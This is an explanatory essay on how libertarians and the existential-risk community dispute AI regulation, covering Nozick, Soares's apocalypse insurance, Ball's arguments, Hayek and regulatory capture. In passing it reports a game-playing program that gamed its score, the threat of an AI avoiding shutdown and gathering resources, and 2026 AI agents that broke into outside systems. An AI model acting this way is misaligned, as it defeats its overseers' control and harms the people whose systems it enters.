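# Libertarians and the existential-risk community on AI regulation: disputes and common ground

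## The two camps and what they share

Libertarians and the existential-risk community are two loose groups of writers, researchers and policy analysts who disagree about how far governments should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Libertarians hold that the state should keep to a few functions, such as courts, police and defence, and most oppose laws that would require a company to get official permission to build or release an AI system. Members of the existential-risk community think AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Most want governments to act to prevent this, though their proposals range from compulsory safety reports to a worldwide ban. The quarrel is odd because the two groups developed together. They read the same economists and wrote on the same mailing lists, and a fair number of people belong to both.

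### Libertarians

People arrive at libertarianism by two quite different arguments, and the difference matters once AI comes up.

Rights-based libertarians think coercion is wrong in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known modern case for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that nobody, including officials, may override people's rights, and that a state may therefore do little more than protect its citizens against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. A programmer who trains an AI model on her own computers, with data she obtained honestly, has attacked nobody. If a law requires her to get a licence first and she keeps refusing, she will face fines and eventually the police. Rights-based libertarians think that threat needs a justification, and that an official's hunch that the model might be dangerous isn't enough. Libertarians disagree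 about whether a large enough risk to bystanders would be.

Consequentialist libertarians judge laws by their results and think that government intervention usually backfires. They argue that officials know too little about the industries they direct and that regulated companies learn to bend the rules in their own favour. Because these are empirical claims, someone who opposes AI licences on these grounds could come to support them if the danger seemed big enough and the regulator competent enough. A follower of Nozick, who argues from rights, would first ask whose rights the programmer is violating. Most libertarian writing on AI policy is consequentialist in tone, probably because legislators ask about costs and benefits, but the same author often argues from both results and rights on one page. People who hold a milder version of either view tend to call themselves classical liberals.

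Much of the libertarian writing on AI regulation comes from a few institutions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, dates from the 1970s. The R Street Institute, also in Washington, is younger and somewhat more pragmatic. Its best-known writer on technology, Adam Thierer, argues for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies by default and government should step in only when somebody can show harm. *Reason* has been the movement's magazine since 1968. Dean Ball is closer to a classical liberal than to a strict libertarian, and he takes the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously than many people who share his distrust of regulators. He worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, then spent some months of 2025 as an AI adviser in the White House, where he helped draft the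 Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

### The existential-risk community

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues aims they would reject.

Misalignment can arise without malice or carelessness, because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They choose a numerical measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts the system's internal parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. The trained system fits that measure, which only approximates what the developers had in mind. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players even though it crashed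 into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

That boat harmed nobody, but the existential-risk community worries about the same gap in a system much more capable than the people who oversee it. Such a system would do better at almost any aim if it avoided being switched off and gathered resources, so even a slightly wrong aim could put it in conflict with its makers. People disagree sharply about how likely this is.

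They also need to distinguish catastrophic risk from existential risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but survivable harm, such as an AI-assisted attack that knocks out a national power grid for a month. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The distinction matters because consequentialist libertarians rely on trial and error to make new technology safe. Survivors of a catastrophe can sue, legislate and build better, but an existential disaster leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

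The definition also covers outcomes short of extinction. A repressive government that technology made almost impossible to remove could qualify, so the existential-risk community's central concept includes a very libertarian fear. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason, wrote one of the earlier treatments of that danger, the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited.

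The community is divided on policy, and its moderate wing wants better information and clearer responsibility. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) listed measures they thought this wing could support. They proposed more technical expertise inside government, a proper science of measuring what AI systems can do, independent auditors, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure duties for companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes damage. Arnold and Toner both worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Toner had sat on OpenAI's board. They wrote the list as a peace offering to a third group, the "AI ethicists", who want regulation because of present harms such as surveillance and the working conditions of data labourers, and who often regard talk of extinction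 as hype.

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may still support a moderate proposal, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at about 70%. That year he and Dean Ball published an article in *Time* that asked for more transparency from the leading AI companies.

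Others want to stop the development of more powerful AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories of the institute's October 2025 letter went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley takes the most extreme position. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, and they want an international ban on building such AI.

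### Common origins

In the early 1990s a few dozen enthusiasts for life extension, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, who called themselves extropians, began talking on a mailing list. Most were libertarians, and their founding principles included "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for how markets and languages organise themselves without a planner. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason, wrote on the list, as did Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager when he found it. Much of the later argument about AI began there, among people who assumed that technology was good and that government mostly hindered it.

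Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and a self-described libertarian, became one of its most important early donors. His views have since moved far from MIRI's, and by 2025 he was warning in interviews that fear of existential risk could lead people to accept a world government.

From 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about why people reason badly and how to reason better. It belonged to a circle of economics blogs around George Mason, where Caplan and Tyler Cowen also taught, and it regularly exposed readers who came for the psychology to market economics. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of a new site, LessWrong, which is still the main meeting place of the "rationalist" community and one of the main places where alignment researchers publish.

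The bloggers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed about AI from the start. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve itself so fast that it overtook everybody else. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many competing firms, as they had in earlier economic revolutions. Much of the present dispute comes from that disagreement, since someone who expects many competitors has less reason to want a government in charge of any of them.

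### What the surveys show

Scott Alexander, who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, ran LessWrong's first reader survey in 2009 and published it as *Survey Results*. Of the 166 respondents, 138 gave a usable answer about their politics, and 62 of those (45%) were libertarians, the largest group. On average, respondents put the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of humanity at 73%, which implies a 27% chance of such a catastrophe. Of the 114 respondents with an opinion on Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement, 85 sided with Yudkowsky.

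Libertarians did not come near 45% again in any of the later surveys listed here.

| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 35% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% |
| 2024 | 279 | 28% | 36% |

Libertarians return to first place in *2022 Survey Results*, but this may be an accident. That year's politics question mistakenly let people write in their own label, which probably took more votes away from some labels than from others. The organisers also changed the list of options over the years. The most popular answer in 2014, "social democratic" at 39%, does not appear in the 2009 results.

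None of these surveys used a random sample. People who saw the survey chose whether to take it, and turnout depended on how heavily the organiser advertised. Alexander wrote in *2012 Survey Results* that his respondents were a small sample of the people one could fairly count as members. He knew of some who plausibly built their lives around the community but had never taken the survey, and more than half of that year's respondents had not answered the year before. A three-point difference between consecutive years is therefore not meaningful, but the fall from 45% to about a quarter is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, most likely the arrival of new readers who had never heard of the extropians.

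Astral Codex Ten has a larger audience. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) drew on 5,975 responses, again from volunteers. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares those readers with the American public, using a long-running survey. Among the readers, 65% were Democrats, against 28% of the public, and 10% were Republicans, against 26%. Another 22% of readers chose "Other", a category that includes libertarians, socialists and neoreactionaries, so the comparison doesn't show how many readers are libertarians. Its author also warns that an AI system wrote much of the analysis code and that readers should be suspicious. The comparison is still useful for showing that reading the blog does not put a person in the existential-risk camp, since 43% of the blog's readers were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI and 35% were not very worried or not worried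 at all.

Readers' politics are a poor guide to the politics of the people who do the work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong. About 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and only four respondents were conservatives. Their scores on a psychological scale of how much people value liberty followed a bell curve, with most in the middle. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, leans further left. About 70% of respondents to its own 2024 survey placed themselves on the left, and 7% chose "libertarian".

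Arnold and Toner write that many people who fear extinction "align more with techno-libertarians". They have a point about where the ideas came from and about a sizeable minority of the readership, but the claim is doubtful as a description of today's alignment researchers.

### Accelerationists and lobbyists

Two other groups often oppose the same bills as libertarians do, and newspaper accounts tend to run all of them together.

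Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began in 2022 among a circle of mostly pseudonymous Twitter accounts. The best known belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos. Effective accelerationists want to maximise technological growth and think that attempts to slow it are the real danger; some are relaxed about machines eventually replacing people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's most widely read text, a 2023 manifesto that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". He also borrows from Hayek, which adds to the confusion between accelerationists and libertarians. But libertarians object to regulation because it is coercive, and would still object if it made technology advance faster.

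Industry lobbyists work for companies with products to sell. They may argue against one safety rule in libertarian language, then support another the next month because it will cost a competitor more.

Public money is a good way to tell libertarians, accelerationists and lobbyists apart. A consistent libertarian opposes a federal subsidy for data centres because the state takes the money from taxpayers by force. An accelerationist has no reason in principle to object, and a lobbyist may well have requested the subsidy. Arnold and Toner write that the Senate's "AI Insight Forums" produced a summary with few concrete recommendations apart from more investment in AI, which they call the one government action that is always popular with industry.

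### The position in December 2026

Neither camp has what it wants. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Many libertarians think these laws will lead to something worse, while people at MIRI think they are hopelessly inadequate to the danger. Both sides can cite new events from 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations and groups for and against regulation spent money on the midterm elections. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on disclosure in 2024. Licences and a halt are harder to agree on because they would require a government to have the power to stop a company before anybody had shown harm.

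## The case for regulating AI from libertarian premises

Libertarians accept that people may use force against someone who is about to hurt them. They could therefore support some rules on AI without giving up their principles, provided they think a developer who puts lives at risk is doing something wrong even before anyone has died. In the 1970s, Robert Nozick worked on the general problem of whether imposing a risk on others is wrong before it causes harm, and his work is useful here although he didn't solve the problem.

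### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which a review in *Reason* treated as central to the book's first part. He asks whether others may cross the boundary without her consent if they compensate her afterwards. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if nobody had crossed.

Some injuries are too severe for anyone to compensate fully. A killer can't compensate the person he killed, so a rule that allowed killing with compensation would in practice forbid it. Nozick thinks a community may also forbid some injuries that money could repair, because people fear them. Suppose a man announces that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, and if he never came you would get nothing for it. Compensation alone also divides the gains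 unfairly, since an attacker who only has to make his victim whole keeps all the gain. The best way to find a fairer split is to make him ask first. Nozick still doesn't want to forbid every crossing of a person's boundaries without consent, because finding and bargaining with everyone affected can cost more than a valuable activity is worth.

A risky act is harder to judge because it may not cross anyone's boundary. Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He considers a fixed limit on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size). But natural-rights theorists think stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could hardly be higher than a penny. If a life is valued at $1 million, for illustration, a penny of expected harm is a one-in-100-million chance of death, and a limit that low would rule out many ordinary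 activities. Nozick finds it difficult to imagine a principled way to draw the line.

A community can respond to a risky act in three ways. It can forbid the act and punish people who do it, even when nobody gets hurt. It can allow the act and make people pay whoever they hurt, or allow it and make them pay everyone they put at risk. Nozick thinks paying everyone at risk is the fairest but usually far too cumbersome. He adds that if death is beyond compensation, paying everyone who runs a risk of death might be the next best option. He also describes how a living person could sell her estate's future claim to a company that buys many such claims, and spend the money now. That might work for factory accidents, but nobody would buy a claim that could be collected only after everyone was dead.

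The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return. Frontier AI developers can't easily use this defence, because a handful of companies impose the risk and almost nobody else can impose a comparable one on them.

Nozick also argues that people who forbid someone's risky act must sometimes compensate him. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anybody. If he is banned from driving, he has to pay for taxis in a society where nearly everyone drives, so those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him for that disadvantage. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation, but he doesn't apply it to every ban. He thinks we owe nothing to a man whom we stop from playing Russian roulette on us. Residents also owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they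 stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process, since he has other ways to earn a living.

A company that trains the largest models looks more like that manufacturer than like the epileptic. If the training were dangerous enough to forbid, its neighbours could forbid it without compensating the company. A student who could no longer run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) would have a better claim to compensation, because nearly everybody uses computer programs. Nozick admits that whether compensation is owed depends a lot on how one describes the act, since Russian roulette could also be described as a dangerous way of having fun.

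Plenty of libertarians reject this chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick treats rights here as claims to compensation, but later in the book as a power to refuse. Jared Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's case for a minimal state, which depends on his account of risk, fails at every step. Libertarians who already accept courts and police can use the chapter without settling that dispute, though anarchists can't. Nozick also left open whether rights must give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", which would include extinction if it includes any outcome.

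### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, argued in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023, posted as So8res) that uncompromising libertarians should be furious with the AI companies.

The argument begins with a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust and threatens a child's health. The dust is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. Libertarians commonly answer that the neighbour must pay for the damage. He will switch to another metal if the bill is high enough.

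Some people take risks that could cause more damage than they can pay for. They keep the gains if they succeed and leave other people with the losses if they fail, which Soares calls "theft with extra steps". Insurance solves this problem for ordinary accidents. If a hundred people each run a 1% risk of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, on average one of them will have an accident, and a pool containing a tenth of everyone's wealth will cover the damage.

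Ordinary insurance is useless against extinction. An insurer could sell the policy cheaply because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they put at risk, directly and in advance, for permission to take that risk. A company that can't afford to pay everyone would have to stop. He thinks small risks do have a price. People put up with aeroplanes overhead, and a strict libertarian might charge the airlines a tiny amount for each flight.

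An invented example gives a sense of the bill. Suppose that developing a certain system carries a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and value each life at $1 million. The expected loss is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $8 trillion,

or $1,000 for every person on Earth, which is more than any AI developer could pay. The result depends heavily on the assumed probability.

| Assumed chance of extinction (illustrative) | Expected loss | Payment per person |
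|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $80 billion | $10 |
| 0.01% | $800 billion | $100 |
| 0.1% | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1% | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 10% | $800 trillion | $100,000 |

At a risk of one in 10,000, a company worth $800 billion would have to give up everything it owned to pay for apocalypse insurance. At one in 100,000, it could pay the premium and keep operating, so requiring the insurance would not always amount to a ban. Soares would set the premium far higher than the table does, because he would multiply the probability by the value of everything humanity might ever achieve.

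He doesn't claim to have a workable policy. Developers might want to pay with a share of the wealth their systems will create, but he doubts that the future is theirs to give away. It is also unclear how much credit a company should get for that wealth if a safer competitor would have produced it a little later, or who should collect on behalf of people not yet born. He would prefer to enforce payment without violence, by having everyone refuse to trade with companies that don't pay. No existing institutions could organise this, so he turns to governments as a last resort, though he isn't confident they will succeed.

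### Slowness as the aim

Consequentialist libertarians can reach a similar conclusion by a much simpler argument, and some who post on LessWrong do. They object to most regulation partly because it makes business and research more expensive, which slows the technical progress and growth they want. But if AI development will by default end with a misaligned system killing everyone, possibly within one or a few decades, then the slowdown they usually object to is a reason to regulate it.

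These libertarians expect regulators to cause delay, as regulators often do, and hope that alignment researchers will use the time. They doubt that government tests would catch a misaligned superintelligence, and they don't assume that a law will have its intended effects. They already agree that governments manage things badly, so that objection doesn't rebut their argument.

Libertarians who favor regulating AI would change their minds if they learned that the default risk was much lower than they think, since a clumsy law could then make matters much worse. They would also reconsider if government involvement sped up development, or delayed it when nobody could use the extra time. For example, alignment researchers would probably have learned almost nothing from a one-year halt to chip production in 2003, because the systems they needed to study didn't exist yet.

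The argument is strongest for people who think extinction is nearly certain, because they have little to lose if a law backfires. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could lose a great deal. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) gives the example of American environmentalists, who won the specific legal powers they had asked for and then saw governments use those powers for other purposes. Libertarians who campaign for AI rules are also probably unusually pessimistic, since a libertarian would have to be very frightened to ask the state for help.

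### Ball's four reasons

In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (May 2026), Dean Ball describes himself as sceptical of existential risk and opposed to pauses and bans. He also opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing and nearly every other proposed AI law. His one exception is catastrophic risk, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced system. He has in mind cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and probably before long biological weapons.

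He gives four reasons for wanting the state to manage these risks. Large-scale death and destruction are bad, which he regards as obvious. National defence is one of the main reasons to have a state, so even a small state has to take an interest in them. Companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. The state will also get involved whatever libertarians prefer.

To explain the problem with incentives, he imagines that an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, he writes, is worth only $800 billion. If a court took the whole company, the victims would still be $4.2 trillion short, and the shareholders would lose no more than they would in an $800 billion disaster. In an example with invented numbers, a safety measure costs $20 billion and removes a 1% chance of the attack. It prevents $50 billion of expected damage but saves the shareholders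 only $8 billion, so they have no financial reason to pay for it. Soares makes the same complaint about limited liability, and people can share it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Ball suspects his practical reason is the most important. He expects national-security officials to try to take control of the most capable models once they understand what the models can do, and to keep them from the public. He cites the Department of War's recent fight with Anthropic as an early sign of this. He argues that libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist can at best briefly delay state intervention, and will have no say in the rules that follow. He would rather define and narrow the state's role first, with private institutions standing between the government and the developers.

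This fear of the security services would justify setting limits even if the models were harmless, so long as officials believed they were dangerous. It is also the easiest part of Ball's case to doubt. A narrow law might restrain officials, or it might give them staff, a budget and some legal authority that they later expand. One reader who replied to Ball worried that a White House order on pre-release review, then still unannounced, could become full control under a later administration. Ball is probably right that officials will act after a disaster with or without a law, but that doesn't mean an earlier law would restrain them.

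Ball's distinction between misuse and existential risk may not hold either. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 don't fit it well, since no malicious user was directing them. Ball and Soares differ mainly over whether extinction is a real possibility. If Ball came to think it was, the badness of the outcome, the duty of defence and the weak incentives would count at least as strongly as they do for cyberattacks.

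### Acting on a guess

Murray Rothbard, the best-known anarchist among modern libertarians, would have rejected most of this. A reader who replied to *Apocalypse insurance* quoted his rule that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it. Rothbard feared that if people could use force against vague future threats, they could excuse any tyranny. His follower Walter Block has argued that flying aeroplanes over someone's house violates no rights, and that the risks of nuclear power are legitimate too. By that standard, nobody may forcibly stop a developer from training an AI system until the system attacks someone.

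Rothbard's rule rests on the principle that nobody may initiate force, which the philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticises for treating risk as all-or-nothing. Another libertarian writer replied that creating a risk of accidental damage is not aggression, unlike pointing a pistol at someone. That reply is hard to accept when the risk is extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Rothbard himself argues partly from consequences, because his warning about tyranny is a prediction about how governments behave, and worse consequences could outweigh the ones he feared.

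Another of Soares's readers looked for a middle way based on the right of self-defence. In his example, Bob stacks dynamite on his own land beside your house and insists that he only likes how it looks. The reader argued that you may stop Bob before he lights the fuse, once a reasonable person would be confident that he is going to hurt you. The same test applies if Bob is building a home-made nuclear reactor and means no harm. Bob could then avoid being stopped by publishing his precautions and letting a competent, widely trusted group inspect the site, which would make that group very like a safety regulator. The reader conceded that people agreed much less about the dangers of AI than about those of reactors, and concluded that persuasion was the only real option for the moment.

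Nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way one can calculate the odds in Russian roulette by counting the chambers. Humanity has no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, and subjective estimates depend on who makes them. Such estimates still have some value, because people have to make decisions about new dangers somehow. But it takes much more confidence to justify closing a company than to justify making it publish its safety tests.

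### Setting the price

The same uncertainty makes it hard to set the charge. One reader tried, using forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100. He valued the world at 20 years of its total output, left out the value of human life, and divided the charge into 77 equal yearly payments. Each came to about $100 billion, which the industry as a whole might conceivably raise. At a 10% risk, which Soares thinks many people in the field would estimate, the charge would be 26 times as large. Yearly payments would also undercompensate people by Soares's own reasoning, because if the world ended in 2040, they would die before receiving the rest.

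The same reader found a loophole in letting developers pay with future wealth. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity 90% could offer to keep 9% instead. That concession would nominally be worth far more than $100 billion, but the company would carry on as before.

Voluntary trade also fails because a developer would need everyone's consent, and some people may refuse any sum. One respondent said that he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but that he wouldn't accept it for any sum if he already had $50 million. One such refusal can stop the project. Unless everybody has that veto, an official or court must decide what price people ought to accept. Many libertarians don't trust anyone with that much discretion, which is why they want courts to enforce a short list of clear prohibitions. Voting wouldn't guarantee a competent official either,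 because a voter who studies the question carefully does all the work and shares the benefit with millions of others.

Soares agreed in his replies that the proposal was underspecified. He was defending the narrower claim that risking other people's lives and property without the means to cover the loss is an indirect form of theft. The objections about pricing don't refute that claim, but they greatly weaken the argument that a market could replace the regulator.

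### Other feared technologies

If developers must pay for externalities, people can claim that almost anything they oppose imposes one. One sceptical reader warned that "internalize your externalities" would become a phrase used to take away his freedom, and another imagined a ban on gay sex justified by the risk that God might send a hurricane. Soares's defenders answered that a real cost calls for a charge, such as a carbon tax on hamburgers, and that courts must decide whether a disputed cost is real. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh gives libertarians another reason not to count mere offence as an externality, which is that nobody can measure it accurately and anyone can fake it.

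Tiny probabilities are harder to exclude. On the 20-years-of-output valuation, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. Some physicists and biologists would owe money on at least one person's estimate of the risk. A libertarian who accepts the argument for AI should probably also accept it for research on engineered pathogens, where a mistake could likewise cause more deaths than any laboratory could pay for. She needn't extend it to a technology that insurers will cover and whose worst failures are survivable.

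Expected harm also doesn't include a technology's benefits. Nozick noted that a society might allow mining and railways but not a version of compulsory Russian roulette that endangers bystanders equally, because it values mining and railways more. The reader who calculated the $100 billion charge similarly argued that an unaffordable premium could block an AI project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a lasting utopia.

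The argument does not cover some of the existential-risk community's fears. AI systems might gradually outcompete people at every job and buy up the world's resources without robbing or injuring anyone. One reader thought libertarians would have to call that fair competition. Another proposed giving every living person a secure property right in a share of the universe now, so that people could live on the proceeds. The first reader doubted that people would keep their shares for long, since a much cleverer AI could talk them into signing the shares away.

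## How regulation goes wrong in the libertarian account

A libertarian can agree that AI developers wrongly endanger other people and still oppose regulation, because she expects regulators to fail or make the danger worse. She can draw on a good deal of economics, most of it written between the 1940s and the 1980s about trucks, banks and medicines. Some of this work applies to AI better than the rest.

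### The knowledge problem

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning board could know enough to run an economy as well as markets do. Many economists in the first half of the twentieth century thought a board could do at least as well, but much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. Officials can't gather such facts into statistics without losing the details that made them useful.

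Prices avoid part of this problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to another metal. Hardly any of them know about the mine, and nobody has told them to change. A planner who wanted the same result would have to find all of them and learn which ones could switch cheaply.

Libertarians think an AI regulator would be in the planner's position. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that neither federal nor state officials know enough to decide what AI should become, so the dispute over which of them should regulate it misses the point. The economist John Cochrane argues from history that regulators failed to foresee what new technologies would do to society, from the printing press to the internet. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *John Cochrane on why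 regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, shared his argument with a mostly unsympathetic audience. Adam Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation does leave room for some foresight. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* mentions an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat.

In September 2026 Thierer used Hayek's ideas to criticise alignment itself, in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had just signed a letter in favour of "pacing the frontier", and politicians were discussing moratoria, government kill switches and nationalisation. Thierer thinks people who treat alignment as an equation they can solve are repeating the central planners' mistake. He quotes Hayek's warning, in his 1974 Nobel lecture, against experts who believe they understand society well enough to direct it.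 He also asks whose values AI systems will follow and who will impose them.

Thierer's objection is a good one against a government that wants to write one list of approved values for every AI model, but a poor one against most technical work on alignment. The researchers who trained the boat-racing program had no dispute about values. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but it went in circles, and a company can have that problem without any central planner. Thierer's questions become harder to avoid when an official has to decide whether a model is aligned well enough to be sold, because researchers have no agreed test for that.

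Hayek also conceded in 1945 that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody would still have to choose them. Knowledge of how a large AI model behaves is mostly of this scientific kind, and the staff of a few companies hold much of it. Officials lack this knowledge now, but they could require a handful of firms to disclose it, which nobody could have done with every user of tin. Developers also have no market price to show them how much danger they are imposing on strangers, whereas a manufacturer can see from the price of tin when to economise. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and gave factory smoke as an example of a harm that prices miss.

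An essay from the Civitas Institute compares language models to the complex orders in Hayek's Nobel lecture. We can understand the general principles of such orders, but we can't predict their exact states. The comparison is awkward for libertarians because it implies that developers can't predict those states either. People who fear extinction will answer that this shared ignorance is the source of the danger.

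The lawyer Preston Byrne thinks uncertainty about AI is a reason to leave people alone. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in an essay, Byrne replied in *Who Aligns the Aligners* (2026) that there is no evidence that AI will destroy humanity, and none that total state control would be the right response. He may be right about total control, but he goes too far in saying there is no evidence of the danger. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems without a malicious user directing them, though that is still a long way from extinction.

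### Capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulated industry comes to shape its rules for its own benefit. The idea goes back largely to *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, in which he argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

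They can do so because the gains go to a few and the costs fall on many. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. No single motorist lost enough to make the subject worth studying, while the refiners had good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler thought the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery that opened. Established companies therefore often prefer barriers against new competitors over subsidies.

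One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines from 1938 and had not let in a single new major carrier by the time he wrote. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers kept falling even though truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences. He also compared the weight limits that states had put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where railway journeys were short, and he found them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Officials acting in the public interest might have set some of the same limits, because heavy trucks ruin bad roads.

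In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how rules that serve an industry can win public support. Baptists in the American South made the moral case for banning liquor sales on Sundays. Bootleggers wanted the same law because they made money selling liquor illegally when the shops were closed.

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly says in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that the reforms were so expensive to comply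 with that many smaller banks left the business.

Andreessen also has money at stake, since he invests in AI companies. That doesn't make him wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He added that SB 53, a California safety law the company had supported, exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

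The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. But Anthropic could still gain at the expense of its large rivals, because a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law requires others to do the same. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes this tactic with the example of a manufacturer that already fits a safety device and may want the law to require it of competitors. He adds that this doesn't show the law is bad, since its benefits to the public may still exceed its costs.

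The accusation changed slightly in 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion that the companies wanted relief from spending enormous sums on a race none of them could win. If they all agreed to slow down, each could spend less without falling behind, much as in a cartel. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' motives, and an agreement could be both profitable and sensible.

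Stigler's general rule has not held up very well. Sunstein, who dealt with thousands of regulations while in government, calls it false. Car manufacturers strenuously opposed a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. In the same collection, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that the drug companies with the most to gain from the 1938 and 1962 American drug laws fought both of them. Peltzman, who admires Stigler, thinks industries often resist a new regulator but gain a great deal of influence over what it does once they have lost. His version fits AI better, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's main AI safety bill of 2024.

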